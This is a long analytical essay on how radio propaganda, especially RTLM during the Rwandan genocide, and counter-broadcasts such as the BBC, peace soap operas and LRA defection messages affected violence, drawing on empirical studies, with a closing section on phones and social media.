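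RTLM also reassured its listeners. In May, Habimana described the Tutsi as a tiny minority that was committing suicide by fighting the majority. Li points out that he was promising Hutu victory while blaming the Tutsi for their own deaths. His description also made joining an attack seem less dangerous.

The evidence that fear moved people to kill comes mostly from the killers themselves. The prisoners Straus interviewed named fear of the rebels among their motives, but self-defence is also a convenient excuse. The Nazi texts that Landry and colleagues analysed contained more words about threats after July 1941 than before, which could equally reflect a worsening war or a campaign to justify killing already under way.

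### Accusation in a mirror

Propagandists can also accuse their intended victims of planning crimes that their own side is preparing. Alison Des Forges, a historian who investigated the Rwandan genocide for Human Rights Watch, brought the term for this, "accusation in a mirror", to wide attention in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999). She described a note on propaganda that investigators had found in the Rwandan town of Butare. Its unknown author recommended the technique, drawing on a book by the French psychologist Roger Mucchielli. Des Forges had no proof that officials or broadcasters had read the note, but she found that they regularly used the technique.

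Kenneth Marcus, an American lawyer, argues in *Accusation in a Mirror* (2012) that the tactic recurs across genocides because it lets people see killing as self-defence. He is mainly concerned that a speaker who accuses the victims without telling anyone to kill them might escape conviction, because international law punishes only "direct" incitement to genocide. He wants courts to treat such accusations as incitement.

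In Li's account, RTLM's stories about gruesome acts by Tutsi also implied what listeners should do to Tutsi, which suggested a method or made an extreme act seem possible. The same broadcast could also give people a reason to kill, as in Marcus's account.

Des Forges describes the episode that comes closest to showing that the tactic works. In March 1992, Radio Rwanda repeatedly broadcast a false warning that Tutsi were about to attack Hutu in Bugesera, a region south of Kigali. Local officials used the warning to persuade people to strike first, and attackers killed hundreds of Tutsi. But soldiers and militiamen led the attacks, so nobody can tell how many people would have joined without the broadcast.

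No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of accusation in a mirror, and one would be hard to design. The tactic differs from other false alarms because the speaker's own side is planning the crime it accuses others of planning. Listeners usually cannot know this, so both kinds of message should affect them in the same way. The concept may therefore be more useful for predicting violence than for explaining why listeners take part, since a false accusation can reveal what the accuser intends to do.

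### Names, places and rewards

Other broadcasts told people whom to attack, where to look and what they could expect afterwards. Explicit instructions made up less of RTLM's output than atrocity stories, but they provide the clearest link between a broadcast and a death, because attackers around Kigali sometimes killed people the station had just named.

RTLM signalled that looters would go unpunished, and it also told Hutu that they stood to lose their property. Habimana warned in January that the enemy was taking it away, so a man who looted a neighbour's house could think of himself as protecting his own property.

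Some broadcasts tried to end quarrels among Hutu, who had recently belonged to rival parties. In June, weeks after most of the victims had died, the presenter Valérie Bemeriki said that "Interahamwe", the name of the ruling party's militia, now applied to all Rwandans who had united against the enemy. Li heard about an opposition activist called Ngerageze who became a militia leader after hearing on RTLM that he should forget parties and think only of ethnicity. The story came from an acquaintance, and Li does not claim to know how much the radio influenced Ngerageze.

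### Judging when speech is dangerous

Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, defines dangerous speech as expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or commit violence against another group. She proposes judging it by the message, the speaker, the audience, the social and historical context, and the medium. Speech can be dangerous without scoring highly on all five. The warning signs she looks for in the message include dehumanization and accusation in a mirror.

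Context can make mild words threatening, so a count of insults or calls to kill would miss some threatening broadcasts. In one such broadcast, quoted in the trial judgment, Barayagwiza recalled asking why people weeded other people's gardens while their own went untended, and being told that they had to work for the Tutsi. Des Forges testified, in a passage reproduced by the ICRC, that there was nothing wrong with ethnic pride, but she thought such statements could increase tension when Hutu Power was defining itself against a minority and threatening violence.

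Nobody seems to have tested the five criteria together, though studies have tested some separately. Enock and Over varied the message, and Arias's soap opera experiment in Mexico compared public with private listening. Coughlin's greater effect in Catholic counties suggests that the match between speaker and audience matters, and Nazi radio had its strongest effects in towns with a history of anti-Semitism. Only the study of Nazi radio measured anything close to violence, and it did not compare different messages.

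The criteria also come largely from studying speech that preceded atrocities. To know how well they predict violence, researchers would need to apply them to many speeches, including some that no violence followed, without knowing what happened after each one. RTLM meets all five criteria, so its case cannot show which mattered most.

One of Benesch's questions about the medium is whether the audience has any other source of news. The man in the calculation stayed at home when he thought RTLM might be inventing massacres, but he would need a reason to suspect that, such as a second station he trusted.

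## Does control over information make propaganda deadly?

Propaganda probably does more harm when its audience has no rival source of news that it can reach, understand and trust. Most rural Rwandans had no such source in 1994. But nobody had a monopoly on Rwandan broadcasting, and RTLM existed because an earlier monopoly had ended. Many governments have also controlled their country's broadcasting without mass killing.

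### A second station

Suppose again that a Hutu farmer hears on RTLM that Tutsi elsewhere have helped to massacre Hutu. The report triples the odds he assigns to his own Tutsi neighbours being dangerous, from 2:98 to 6:98, which is enough to make him attack them.

Now a second station says that the massacre never happened. He thinks it would deny the story with a probability of 20 percent if his neighbours were dangerous and 60 percent if they were not. The odds become

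(2 ÷ 98) × 3 × (0.2 ÷ 0.6) = 2 ÷ 98

He is back at 2 percent and stays at home.

The denial changes nothing if he cannot receive the second station or understand its language. It also changes nothing if he thinks the station would deny the story whether or not it was true, because the last ratio is then 1. More stations can even make him more likely to believe a lie. If two stations under the same control tell the same lie and he thinks their reports are independent, the second report triples the odds again, raising the probability to about 16 percent.

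A rival station can correct a false story, but it cannot reduce the danger of refusing to kill. An accurate foreign report that soldiers and militiamen were massacring Tutsi might even have reassured a would-be looter that the authorities were on his side.

### What Rwandans could read and hear

Rwanda had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers, according to Yanagizawa-Drott. They covered the whole political spectrum but had few rural readers. Most people got their news only from radio, and RTLM quickly became the most popular station. This fits the hypothesis. So does RTLM's weaker effect in better-educated communes, though schooling could have mattered for other reasons.

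The range of radio stations available in Rwanda fits less well with the idea that information was controlled. *Rwandan Radios*, a State Department memo of 3 May 1994 (Mann, 1994), listed three major stations: the government's, RTLM, and Radio Muhabura, which the rebels ran clandestinely. Straus adds that people in Rwanda could also hear the BBC and Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster.

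These stations may have offered little competition, because a listener who could receive five stations might not have had one he could both understand and believe. A Hutu who thought the rebels were coming to kill him had no reason to believe their radio. Farmers who needed a mayor to explain RTLM's French programmes would have needed the same help with a foreign broadcast in French. After Radio Rwanda's moderate staff left, the two domestic stations carried much the same propaganda.

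That defence of the hypothesis is reasonable, but if every station that failed to restrain people counts as unusable, no evidence could count against it. A fair test would need a measure of which stations people understood and trusted before the killing began, and none seems to exist for Rwanda.

### Rival broadcasts in Russia, Germany and Italy

The closest test of the farmer's reasoning comes from Russian television. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) studied NTV, a national channel independent of the government, during the 1999 parliamentary election. People who watched it were more likely to vote for opposition parties, even after the researchers controlled for each person's voting intention a month earlier. This control matters because opposition supporters already had more reason to watch NTV.

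NTV had less influence on people who also got political news elsewhere and on those who knew more about politics. It had more influence on retired people, who watched much more television. This would make sense if people discount a source once they can compare it with another, although those who seek out several sources may simply have firmer opinions. NTV was the rival to state media, so the result applies to honest broadcasters as well as propagandists.

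In wartime Germany the rival was the BBC, broadcasting from an enemy country. Several of the economists who had studied prewar Nazi radio examined whether BBC broadcasts encouraged resistance (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2020, *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*). They counted treason cases from more than 900 towns and cities in 1943 and 1944, for offences ranging from defeatist remarks to the plot to kill Hitler. To separate the effect of bombing from that of local politics, they used the winds over each city, which affected where bombers could go. They used predicted signal strength to estimate the effect of the BBC.

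Doubling the weight of bombs on a town increased the number of resistance cases by 4.8 percent. The BBC added to this effect. If its availability had been one standard deviation better, the Allies could have produced the same resistance with 25.3 percent less bombing. But Adena and colleagues describe the effect of radio alone as "rather limited".

Their explanation is that bombing let people check the news. When the German government said the war was going well, people could see from the bomb damage that the BBC's contrary reports were right. Germans had good reasons to distrust an enemy station, so they may have needed this confirmation to believe it. Treason cases are an imperfect measure, since they include only people the authorities caught. Most acts of opposition in the data also did nothing to protect the regime's victims. The study therefore shows that a rival source could weaken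 loyalty to the regime, but not that it could reduce persecution.

The BBC had a much larger effect in Italy, apparently for a different reason. From September 1943 German forces occupied the centre and north of the country with the support of Italian fascists, while partisans fought both. To keep foreign news out, the fascist regime had set aside 60 million lire for jamming stations in 1940, and from 1941 anyone who listened to the BBC risked two months in prison, a fine and the loss of their radio.

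People listened to the BBC anyway. In a survey in Sicily in the autumn of 1943, 61 percent of respondents said they had done so. The Allied armies, which had just captured the island, ran the survey, so some people may have given the answer they thought the soldiers wanted. Of those who listened to fascist or German radio, two thirds were interested in the music and only 7 percent in the news.

Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020), in *War of the Waves*, found an unusual way to measure the BBC's effect. Its signal reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, and sunspots changed how well this worked. Reception therefore rose and fell from month to month, by different amounts in different places, for reasons that had nothing to do with the war. The researchers followed 5,873 municipalities in the months around the liberation of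 their provincial capitals:

episodes = β × BBC signal + weather + municipality effect + month effect + error

Nobody recorded partisan attacks month by month, so the outcome is the number of violent episodes in which Germans or fascists responded to resistance. An average municipality had 0.051 a month. The estimate of β is 0.029 for each decibel, and one standard deviation of the signal is 5.4 decibels, so a change of that size added

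0.029 × 5.4 = 0.157

episodes a month, or about three times the average. This makes the effect sound larger than it usually was. The standard deviation includes lasting differences between north and south and swings common to all places, which the regression removes, so the differences it actually compares are smaller.

The finding of some effect is more secure. Gagliarducci and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with false signals based on sunspots from 1947 to 2017, and almost none produced as large an estimate as the real signal (*p* = 0.001). The Rwandan coverage map lacks a similar noise test.

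The BBC's Italian service combined news with coded messages to partisans. A sentence such as "The hen laid an egg" might signal an airdrop of weapons to a brigade. Only recent good reception led to more resistance. If the news had gradually turned Italians against the occupation, good reception in earlier months should have increased later resistance too. The effect of recent reception was about two thirds larger close to the liberation, when partisans had most reason to coordinate with the Allies. Total reception during the occupation was also unrelated to the results of the 1946 elections. The researchers conclude that the BBC coordinated people who were already willing to fight.

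Fascist radio had no observable effect on the violence. A trusted rival may have made it harmless, but the regime was also losing the war by then, which could also explain the result. The Allies' own propaganda stations in liberated cities had no observable effect either, even though they were on the more trusted side. The Italian study therefore offers little support for the idea that rival news works by correcting beliefs. It suggests instead that a monopoly matters because it denies opponents a way to organise. Resistance also brought harm to civilians, who were the victims in about half of the violent episodes.

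### When a monopoly starts to break

Snyder and Ballentine (1996), in *Nationalism and the Marketplace of Ideas*, challenged the view that free speech is the natural cure for nationalist propaganda. They argued that the most dangerous time may be when a government's monopoly on the press begins to break down. Leaders who fear losing power then have to compete for popular support, and nationalist appeals are an easy way to win it.

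In a well-developed market for ideas, people quickly contradict false claims. Snyder and Ballentine thought new democracies often lacked the means to do this. The old elite keeps control of much of the media even after the law allows competition. Audiences split along ethnic lines, and each group hears only its own side. Few journalists have the training or protection to check what politicians say. Under these conditions, freeing the media can give nationalist myths more outlets without exposing them to more criticism.

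Jack Snyder took the argument further in a later book. According to *Snyder*, adambrown.info's reading notes on the book, he thought a partial monopoly might be worse than a complete one, because people know to be sceptical of media that the state openly controls.

RTLM is a good example. Rwandans were suspicious of the government's station but believed RTLM, even though the president was its largest shareholder. In the farmer's calculation, they counted a second outlet of the same elite as an independent source. Under complete state control, the extremists could not have passed off their broadcasts as independent.

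But it would not have denied them a radio station. Radio Rwanda had broadcast the false warning that preceded the Bugesera massacres in March 1992, sixteen months before RTLM went on air. In Germany, radio helped the Nazi party after the government had tightened its control over broadcasting, whereas Snyder and Ballentine feared the loosening of control. And Rwanda's media opened up during a civil war and a peace process that threatened the ruling elite, either of which could have made propaganda more extreme without any change in the law.

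They advised building reliable institutions before removing controls on speech. Rwanda shows how difficult this can be, because the information minister tried to restrain RTLM while the president's own circle owned the station.

### Should someone have jammed RTLM?

Dallaire wanted RTLM taken off the air, and American officials considered it at least twice. President Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, asked the Pentagon about jamming in late April. Frank Wisner, the Pentagon's third-ranking official, replied on 5 May. According to a summary by Ferroggiaro (2001), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the genocide, Wisner called jamming "ineffective and expensive" and thought it wiser to help with relief. His reasons, according to the Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda*, were the mountainous terrain and the danger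 to a slow aircraft.

Senator Edward Kennedy raised the question of jamming the station again on 1 June. The Pentagon's internal answer, dated 9 June, is in the files released as the US Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994). According to that answer, no ground transmitter outside Rwanda could have jammed the station. The only suitable equipment was Commando Solo, an Air National Guard aircraft that cost about $8,500 an hour and had little protection against attack. It would have had to jam the broadcasts around the clock until the massacres ended.

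At that rate, a day of jamming would have cost $204,000. The usual estimate of $4 million would have paid for about 20 days, and the ten weeks from Wisner's memo to the end of the broadcasts would have cost about $14 million. For comparison, the State Department was giving the UN $19 million in July to help with the refugee crisis that followed. The terrain is also a weak objection, because ridges blocked RTLM's own signal in much of the country, and an aircraft flying above them would have had a clearer path into many valleys. The flights would, however, have put the crew at risk.

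The legal objections were that jamming by the United States alone would violate international broadcasting agreements, and that jamming through the UN would probably require a mandate under Chapter VII of its charter, which allows coercive measures. The memo also warned that either would call into question the neutrality of whoever did the jamming. State Department lawyers had already dismissed the idea as a "non-starter" in early May. But the law was a serious obstacle mainly because no powerful government wanted to remove it. The Security Council approved a Chapter VII operation on 22 June, a week after France announced that it wanted to intervene.

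Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate suggests that jamming RTLM would have kept some people from joining the killing, but fewer than the figure of 51,000 participants implies, because most of the victims were dead by the time Wisner refused. Suppose that a quarter of the participation was still to come, that RTLM accounted for a tenth of it, and that jamming would have removed the whole effect at once. About 12,750 fewer people would then have taken part, at about $1,100 each. These assumptions are optimistic, because people would have remembered what they had already heard, and the broadcasts' true effect on participation may be close to zero. Alan Kuperman, whom Straus cites, doubted that the broadcasts were essential, partly because the military had its own communications. Even so, a small chance of keeping a few thousand people from joining the killing would have justified spending $14 million.

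Jamming, however, would have left Rwandans with Radio Rwanda rather than a rival source of news. At a State Department meeting on 26 April, officials listed a radio campaign among the ways to stop the massacres and proposed using Voice of America to tell Rwandans how outsiders saw the situation. Sue Patrick, who took part, objected that none of the proposals would take the machetes out of the killers' hands. She was right about the men at the roadblocks, but a broadcast might have reached people who had not yet decided whether to join them.

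A year later, US officials were more willing to act. When a Hutu extremist station began broadcasting against Tutsi from near the border between Burundi and Zaire, the US Department of Defense looked for ways to shut it down. In July 1995 its staff suggested helping Burundi's government buy and learn to use jamming equipment. This avoided much of the legal problem because Burundi's government wanted the station silenced, whereas Rwanda's government had been behind the station there.

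### Neither necessary nor sufficient

RTLM did not need a monopoly on broadcasting to contribute to the killing, since Rwanda had none. A monopoly is also not enough to cause mass killing. Yanagizawa-Drott cites a count of nearly fifty genocides and political mass killings since 1945, and far more governments than that have controlled their country's only broadcaster, including democracies such as France and Sweden.

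The looser claim that propaganda becomes deadly only when people have no rival source they can use is harder to rule out. Coughlin and *The Birth of a Nation* both influenced Americans who had a free press, but the evidence that the film led to killings is thin. Germany is the better counterexample, because in 1943 and 1944 many Germans could hear the BBC, and some believed it, while the murder of Europe's Jews continued. The men who ran the camps did not need the public to believe German radio. A rival station that farmers understood and trusted might have made more difference in Rwanda, where the organisers needed large numbers of civilians to join in.

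## Can radio reduce violence?

Radio probably reduced violence in central Africa, where stations urged fighters of the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group from Uganda, to go home. In Rwanda after the genocide, a radio soap opera made people more willing to disagree openly, and government broadcasts may have increased trust between ethnic groups, but the studies of these broadcasts did not measure violence. In eastern Congo, a talk show meant to promote tolerance made listeners less tolerant.

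### A soap opera about two villages

In 2004 the non-governmental organisation La Benevolencija began broadcasting the soap opera *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") in Rwanda. It follows two fictional communities. A land shortage and official favouritism turn them against each other, and the poorer one attacks. A young couple, one from each side, defy their leaders and start a coalition for peace. The government restricted public talk of ethnicity, so the scripts never mention Hutu or Tutsi, but the parallel was clear. Kogen's evaluation for the producer, *Assessing Impact, Evaluating Adaptability* (2014), put the programme's reach in Rwanda at about 90 percent of its target audience.

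The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested *New Dawn* in its first year (*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, 2009). Unlike researchers who study RTLM, she could decide who listened. She paired each of twelve communities with a similar one. Eight were ordinary villages, two were communities of genocide survivors, and two were communities of Twa, a small minority. She randomly chose one community in each pair to hear the programme, while the other heard a soap opera about health and AIDS.

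Once a month for a year, research assistants visited each community and played four 20-minute episodes, 16 hours in all, to about 40 adults. In both groups, listeners sat together, shared drinks and talked about the story afterwards, so the only planned difference between the groups was what they heard. At the end, Paluck's team asked all 480 people how far they agreed with statements about personal beliefs and about social norms, meaning what people do or ought to do.

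| Statement | Paluck's category | *New Dawn* listeners compared with health listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | No clear difference |
| Bystanders to evil acts share responsibility | Belief | No clear difference |
| People can recover from trauma | Belief | Agreed less |
| I advise my children to marry within our group | Norm | Agreed less |
| It is naive to trust | Norm | Agreed less |
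| We should keep quiet when we disagree | Norm | Agreed less |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | No clear difference |

The programme therefore failed to teach its lessons about violence and trauma. In group discussions, its listeners were more likely to blame violence on "evil people" (17 percent of comments, against 5 percent), a view the scripts explicitly disputed. But the programme did change what people thought they should do. Someone with a 50 percent chance of advising a child to marry within the group would have had about a 40 percent chance after a year of *New Dawn*.

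Paluck suggests that the programme did not change beliefs because Rwandans had too much experience of mass violence. It taught that such violence builds up gradually, but one participant remembered that it "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

The results separate beliefs from norms less clearly than they seem to. "It is naive to trust" could just as well be a belief, and each idea was measured by a single question. The answers that changed were also mostly about how the listener ought to behave. Answers did not change on the statement about mistrust, which came closest to measuring what listeners thought their neighbours were really like. So the experiment is better evidence that radio can change people's sense of what is proper than that it changed what they expected from others, and coordination requires a change in those expectations.

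### Who should keep the stereo?

At a farewell party in each community, the researchers gave the group one portable stereo with tapes of the programme and suggested they decide how to share it. Two researchers quietly took notes at the back. In the health groups, someone usually proposed giving the stereo to the local official, everyone agreed, and the discussion ended. In the *New Dawn* groups, someone usually objected that the listeners could look after it themselves.

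*Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution* (Paluck and Green, 2009) added two prisons holding people accused of taking part in the genocide, bringing the sample to 14 sites and 556 people. The seven *New Dawn* groups raised nine objections in total to the first proposal, compared with one from the seven health groups.

That is a large difference in a very small sample. Two of the seven pairs tied, and in the other five the *New Dawn* group objected more. If the programme had no effect, all five would differ in the same direction, whichever it was, one time in 16 by chance. Paluck and Green report a smaller probability (*p* < 0.03) because their test uses an approximation that is unreliable with so few pairs. But comments about the group's ability to cooperate showed a similar pattern, and so did two other exercises.

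In private interviews, 80 percent of participants said there was mistrust in their community, whichever programme they had heard. When the researchers raised the question in front of neighbours, more than 60 percent of the comments in most groups that had heard the health programme denied it, as the government's official line of unity encouraged them to. In the *New Dawn* groups, fewer than 20 percent of comments denied it.

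In the other exercise, participants acted out the end of a scene in which hungry refugees approach their village. Every group let the refugees in. The health groups mostly proposed asking the government or an aid organisation to feed them, while the *New Dawn* groups mostly offered to share what they had.

The programme did not make people more willing to greet, work with or share a beer with members of another group. Its effect on dissent also seems to have depended on how safe it was to dissent. In the northwest, once the base of Hutu extremism and now under close government watch, neither community raised any objection about the stereo. This could be chance, since there was only one pair of communities there, but it is what one would expect if people speak up only when doing so carries little risk.

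It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. After the experiment, Paluck and Green gave the health groups the *New Dawn* tapes, and a year later both sets of listeners gave similar answers to survey questions. The health groups may have caught up, or the effect may have worn off.

La Benevolencija made a similar drama in Burundi. *Assessing the impact of a media based intervention to prevent intergroup violence* compares listeners with non-listeners there, and reports that listeners were more tolerant and trusting but no different in their obedience to leaders. People chose whether to listen, so the programme may have attracted those who were already more tolerant.

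Silva, Bothen and colleagues (2022) reviewed such studies for the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, in *Mass Media, Behaviour Change & Peacebuilding*. They concluded that media change behaviour mainly through norms rather than attitudes. In their best example, videos about domestic abuse in Uganda made viewers more willing to report it, and women experienced less of it over the following six months, although viewers' attitudes to such violence had not measurably changed.

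The conclusion that radio changes norms but not personal opinions is probably too general. *Trusted authorities can change minds and shift norms during conflict* describes a study in northeastern Nigeria, where researchers played people a radio clip during a survey about former associates of Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group. The study found that personal opinions can change too. Who delivers a message may matter more than whether it addresses beliefs or norms.

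### When talking made it worse

Rwandan listeners spent most of their time after each episode discussing it, and Paluck suspected that this helped the programme work. In eastern Congo, where armed conflict continued, she tested whether encouraging discussion would help further. All the participating regions received a soap opera about conflict and cooperation. In a randomly chosen half, stations also aired a talk show that asked listeners to consider tolerant opinions and other groups' points of view.

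After a year, people in the talk-show regions discussed these subjects more. But *Is it better not to talk?* (2010) reports that they were also less tolerant, more conscious of grievances and less willing to help people they disliked in their community. An early summary quoted by the economist Chris Blattman adds that the discussions improved some democratic attitudes but strengthened the view that violence can be useful in politics. People also donated less food aid to other ethnic groups.

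Blattman wondered whether a different presenter or different topics would have produced the same result. The experiment tested only one show, so it cannot settle that question. The soap opera also aired in every region, so the experiment does not show whether the drama itself did any good. A later experiment with 1,522 people in the same part of Congo, *Do Mass Media Interventions Effectively Promote Peace in Contexts of Ongoing Violence?* (2015), found mixed effects from a peace drama.

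Paluck's next study suggests that discussion is risky when people already have opinions about the subject. In Juba, the capital of South Sudan, she assigned small groups of friends and neighbours to hear radio programmes with or without a moderated discussion. *Entertaining, Informing, Discussing* reports that discussion helped people learn about unfamiliar subjects, such as anti-corruption law, and made them more likely to report corruption. When the subject was women in politics, on which most people already had opinions, discussion made attitudes more negative. Congolese listeners likewise already had views about their enemies, and discussion may have reminded them of their grievances and shown them how many neighbours felt the same way.

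### The government's voice

Radio Rwanda, which broadcast propaganda against Tutsi in 1994, now broadcasts the message that all citizens are simply Rwandans. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) studied 438 people in 52 villages, some of which could not receive the station because of the terrain. They controlled for RTLM's old coverage and for genocide prosecutions. Researchers in Rwanda may not ask people whether they are Hutu or Tutsi, so Blouin and Mukand asked about eligibility for a reparations fund open only to Tutsi survivors.

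In villages with reception, people were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a partner from the other ethnic group for a shared task. Villagers also played a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to give a partner who may or may not return some of it. When players chose in private, they offered 47 percent more to the other ethnic group in villages with reception than in those without. Offers within an ethnic group were no higher, so the broadcasts do not seem to have made people more trusting in general.

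The obvious objection is that Rwandans hide what they think, so broadcasts might teach listeners what to pretend to believe. A law against "genocide ideology" makes it dangerous to seem prejudiced, the ruling party has informants in the villages, and scholars such as Susan Thomson argue that people only pretend to be reconciled.

Blouin and Mukand tested this by having some people play the trust game in public. In areas without reception, public offers were more than 25 percent higher than private ones, which suggests that people there were acting for an audience. The two were about the same in areas with reception. The researchers conclude that the broadcasts had brought private feelings into line with public behaviour.

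But people who hear the government's message every day may just be careful to behave correctly, even when a researcher promises them privacy. If so, they would make the same offer in both games without trusting anyone more.

A memory test is evidence against this. Participants saw pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men paired with neutral statements, and later had to recall who had said what. Someone who tends to confuse one Hutu with another, but not with a Tutsi, is sorting people by ethnicity. Participants in villages with reception were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to do this. Such mistakes are hard to fake, particularly without knowing what the test is for. However, the test measures how readily people notice ethnicity, and someone who stops noticing it in strangers can still resent neighbors from the other group.

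Radio Rwanda's broadcasts seem to have affected willingness to mix, which *New Dawn* did not. Villagers within range had heard Radio Rwanda for years, while *New Dawn*'s listeners heard 16 hours, and the two studies measured willingness differently. Blouin and Mukand's estimates also rely on hills blocking the signal rather than on random assignment. If the station still reaches most of the country, as it did in 1994, villages without reception are unusual, and with only 52 villages it is hard to check whether they differ in other ways.

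### "Come home"

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) began fighting the Ugandan government in the late 1980s and became notorious for abducting children and making them kill. Uganda offered LRA fighters an amnesty in 2000, but many were afraid to return. Some had been forced to murder their own relatives, and the LRA killed members it suspected of disloyalty.

Two stations in northern Uganda began addressing these fears. Parents told sons and daughters in the bush that they were forgiven, and former fighters went on air to prove they were alive and free. Other messages explained where and how to surrender. In 2008 a military offensive scattered the LRA across remote parts of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. The United Nations and aid groups then built or enlarged stations there to broadcast similar messages.

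In *The Reach of Radio* (2020), Armand, Atwell and Gomes estimated the broadcasts' effects between 2008 and 2015. They divided the region into squares of 14 by 14 kilometres and calculated how many minutes of messages each could receive per day. This depended on the terrain, when stations began broadcasting, and whether the signals of several stations happened to overlap. As in the German radio study, they compared each square with its own past, which removes lasting differences between places.

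The 2018 working paper version of *The Reach of Radio* found that brief daily exposure had small effects. An extra 20 minutes of messages a day was associated with 3 percent fewer deaths, 1 percent more fighters and captives returning home, and 1 percent fewer attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces. More than an hour a day was associated with almost 15 percent fewer deaths and 6 percent more returnees.

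The published study attributes about 1,151 fewer deaths and 297 of the 2,073 recorded returnees (14 percent) to the broadcasts over the whole period, according to the American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020). The working paper had estimated 2,222 to 2,586 fewer deaths and 520 returnees. The totals roughly halved before publication, which shows how much they depend on modelling choices, though the direction of the effect stayed the same.

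The published totals imply nearly four lives saved for each extra returnee. That is possible, given how violent the LRA was, but some of the reduction in deaths may have come from fighters who heard the messages and stayed, since a man thinking of surrendering has reason to avoid further crimes. The working paper found some evidence of such a direct effect.

In a survey by Invisible Children, an American charity that supported the stations, 89 percent of the former fighters who responded said the messages influenced their decision to escape. This is compatible with the estimate of 14 percent, because a message can influence someone who would have escaped anyway. The working paper cites two surveys of former fighters, and both leave out everyone who heard the messages and stayed.

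The working paper found that the broadcasts reduced killings of villagers but increased looting, apparently because the LRA was losing members and had to steal to survive. It found no clear effect on abductions.

The effect of the messages varied with crop prices. When the world price of cotton rose, violence fell in places that grew it and the broadcasts had more effect. When the price of groundnut (peanut) oil rose, violence increased in places that grew groundnuts and the broadcasts had less effect. Expensive cotton may have raised civilian wages and given fighters a reason to go home, while expensive groundnuts gave them more to steal, but Armand and colleagues could not establish the reason. A statistical procedure also picked these two crops from a long list of commodities, so the pattern would be more convincing if it appeared in another conflict.

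The main estimate has a weakness that the imaginary stations cannot reveal. The UN and aid groups chose where to expand broadcasts, and they may have chosen places where other efforts against the LRA were also growing. Armand and colleagues controlled for military activity, which removes part of this problem. The LRA also moved in small bands, and if some left areas with broadcasts for areas without them, the comparison would count displaced violence as prevented violence.

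### How much like hate radio?

RTLM assured people that nobody would punish them for killing, and the "come home" messages assured the same to people who had already killed. Listeners had grounds to believe these assurances, because the authorities in Rwanda really were protecting killers and Uganda had passed an amnesty. Word of mouth also mattered in both places. In Armand and colleagues' survey, about two thirds of former LRA members had heard the messages on the radio, but 94 percent had heard other members discussing them.

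The estimates are also proportionally similar, at 14 percent of LRA returnees and about 10 percent of participation in the genocide. But that amounts to 297 returnees over eight years, compared with some 51,000 participants in the genocide in about three months. The LRA was small, and its members risked death by leaving. RTLM urged large numbers of people to do what armed men in their villages were already pressing them to do.

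The soap opera is harder to compare with RTLM because the studies measured different things. For RTLM, researchers know how many people the courts later accused. For *New Dawn*, they know what listeners thought and said in peacetime, but they have no count of attacks committed or prevented. Paluck argues that pressure from social norms can promote ethnic violence as well as restrain it, and Silva and colleagues state that RTLM made extreme violence appear normal. That may be right, but nobody surveyed Rwandans about norms in the spring of 1994.

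Reducing violence may also require persuading more people than starting it does. A few dozen militiamen can carry out a massacre even if most of the village disapproves. A broadcast could stop them only if it led enough neighbours to refuse together. *New Dawn* made people more willing to object to an official's control of a stereo, but not in the communities where they had most reason to fear the government.

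## Did phones and social media repeat the pattern?

Phones and social media seem to have made some violence more likely, but the evidence is weaker than the best evidence on radio. In Africa, recorded armed conflict is more common in areas with phone coverage and less common where more people own radios. In Germany, attacks on refugees rose most in towns with many far-right Facebook users when those users were posting about refugees. In Myanmar, anti-Rohingya propaganda spread on Facebook before and during the army's mass killings, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

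A radio station sends one message to everyone in range, while phone users choose whom to tell. On social media, users also pass messages on, and the platform's software ranks the posts each person sees.

### Phone coverage and armed conflict

In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), Pierskalla and Hollenbach divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres across and tested whether those with phone coverage in 2007 were more likely to have deadly organised violence in 2008. About 37 percent of squares had coverage, and 3.3 percent had violence. An otherwise average square without coverage had about a 1 percent chance of violence that year. Coverage raised this by half a percentage point in the simplest model and by up to three points in models that allowed for differences between countries.

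They attribute the result to coordination. Rebels take great risks for a cause that would benefit many others, so each has reason to leave the fighting to someone else. Phones help commanders keep track of group members and time attacks by groups far apart, and help sympathisers spread news of government abuses. People can share a phone, so coverage may matter even to those who don't own one.

Because phone companies choose where to build, Pierskalla and Hollenbach also used an instrumental variable, the quality of each country's business regulation, which affects how quickly private networks expand. They estimated that coverage raised the chance of violence by 29 percentage points. That is too large to believe, because if a third of squares had coverage, it would have added about 10 points to the overall rate, which was only 3.3 percent. Countries with better regulation also differ in many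 other ways that could affect conflict.

*Mobile phone coverage and violent conflict* (Ackermann, Awaworyi Churchill and Smyth, 2021), a later study using monthly data from 32 African countries from 2008 to 2018, also found that coverage increased conflict. The chance of conflict in a given grid square and month was 0.39 percent, and coverage raised it by 0.28 percentage points. The increase came from fighting that did not involve the state, and it was smaller where the economy was growing.

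Phones can also help forces fighting insurgents. Pierskalla and Hollenbach cite research by Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann, who found that insurgents in Iraq carried out fewer successful attacks as the mobile network expanded. Shapiro and Weidmann thought this was because American and Iraqi forces could monitor calls and residents could report insurgents more safely.

### Violence that nobody reports

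Phones also make it easier for journalists to learn about violence, and most conflict data come largely from news reports. Suppose ten clashes occur in an area with phone coverage and ten in an area without it. If reporters hear about nine clashes in the first area and six in the second, the area with phone coverage will appear 50 percent more violent.

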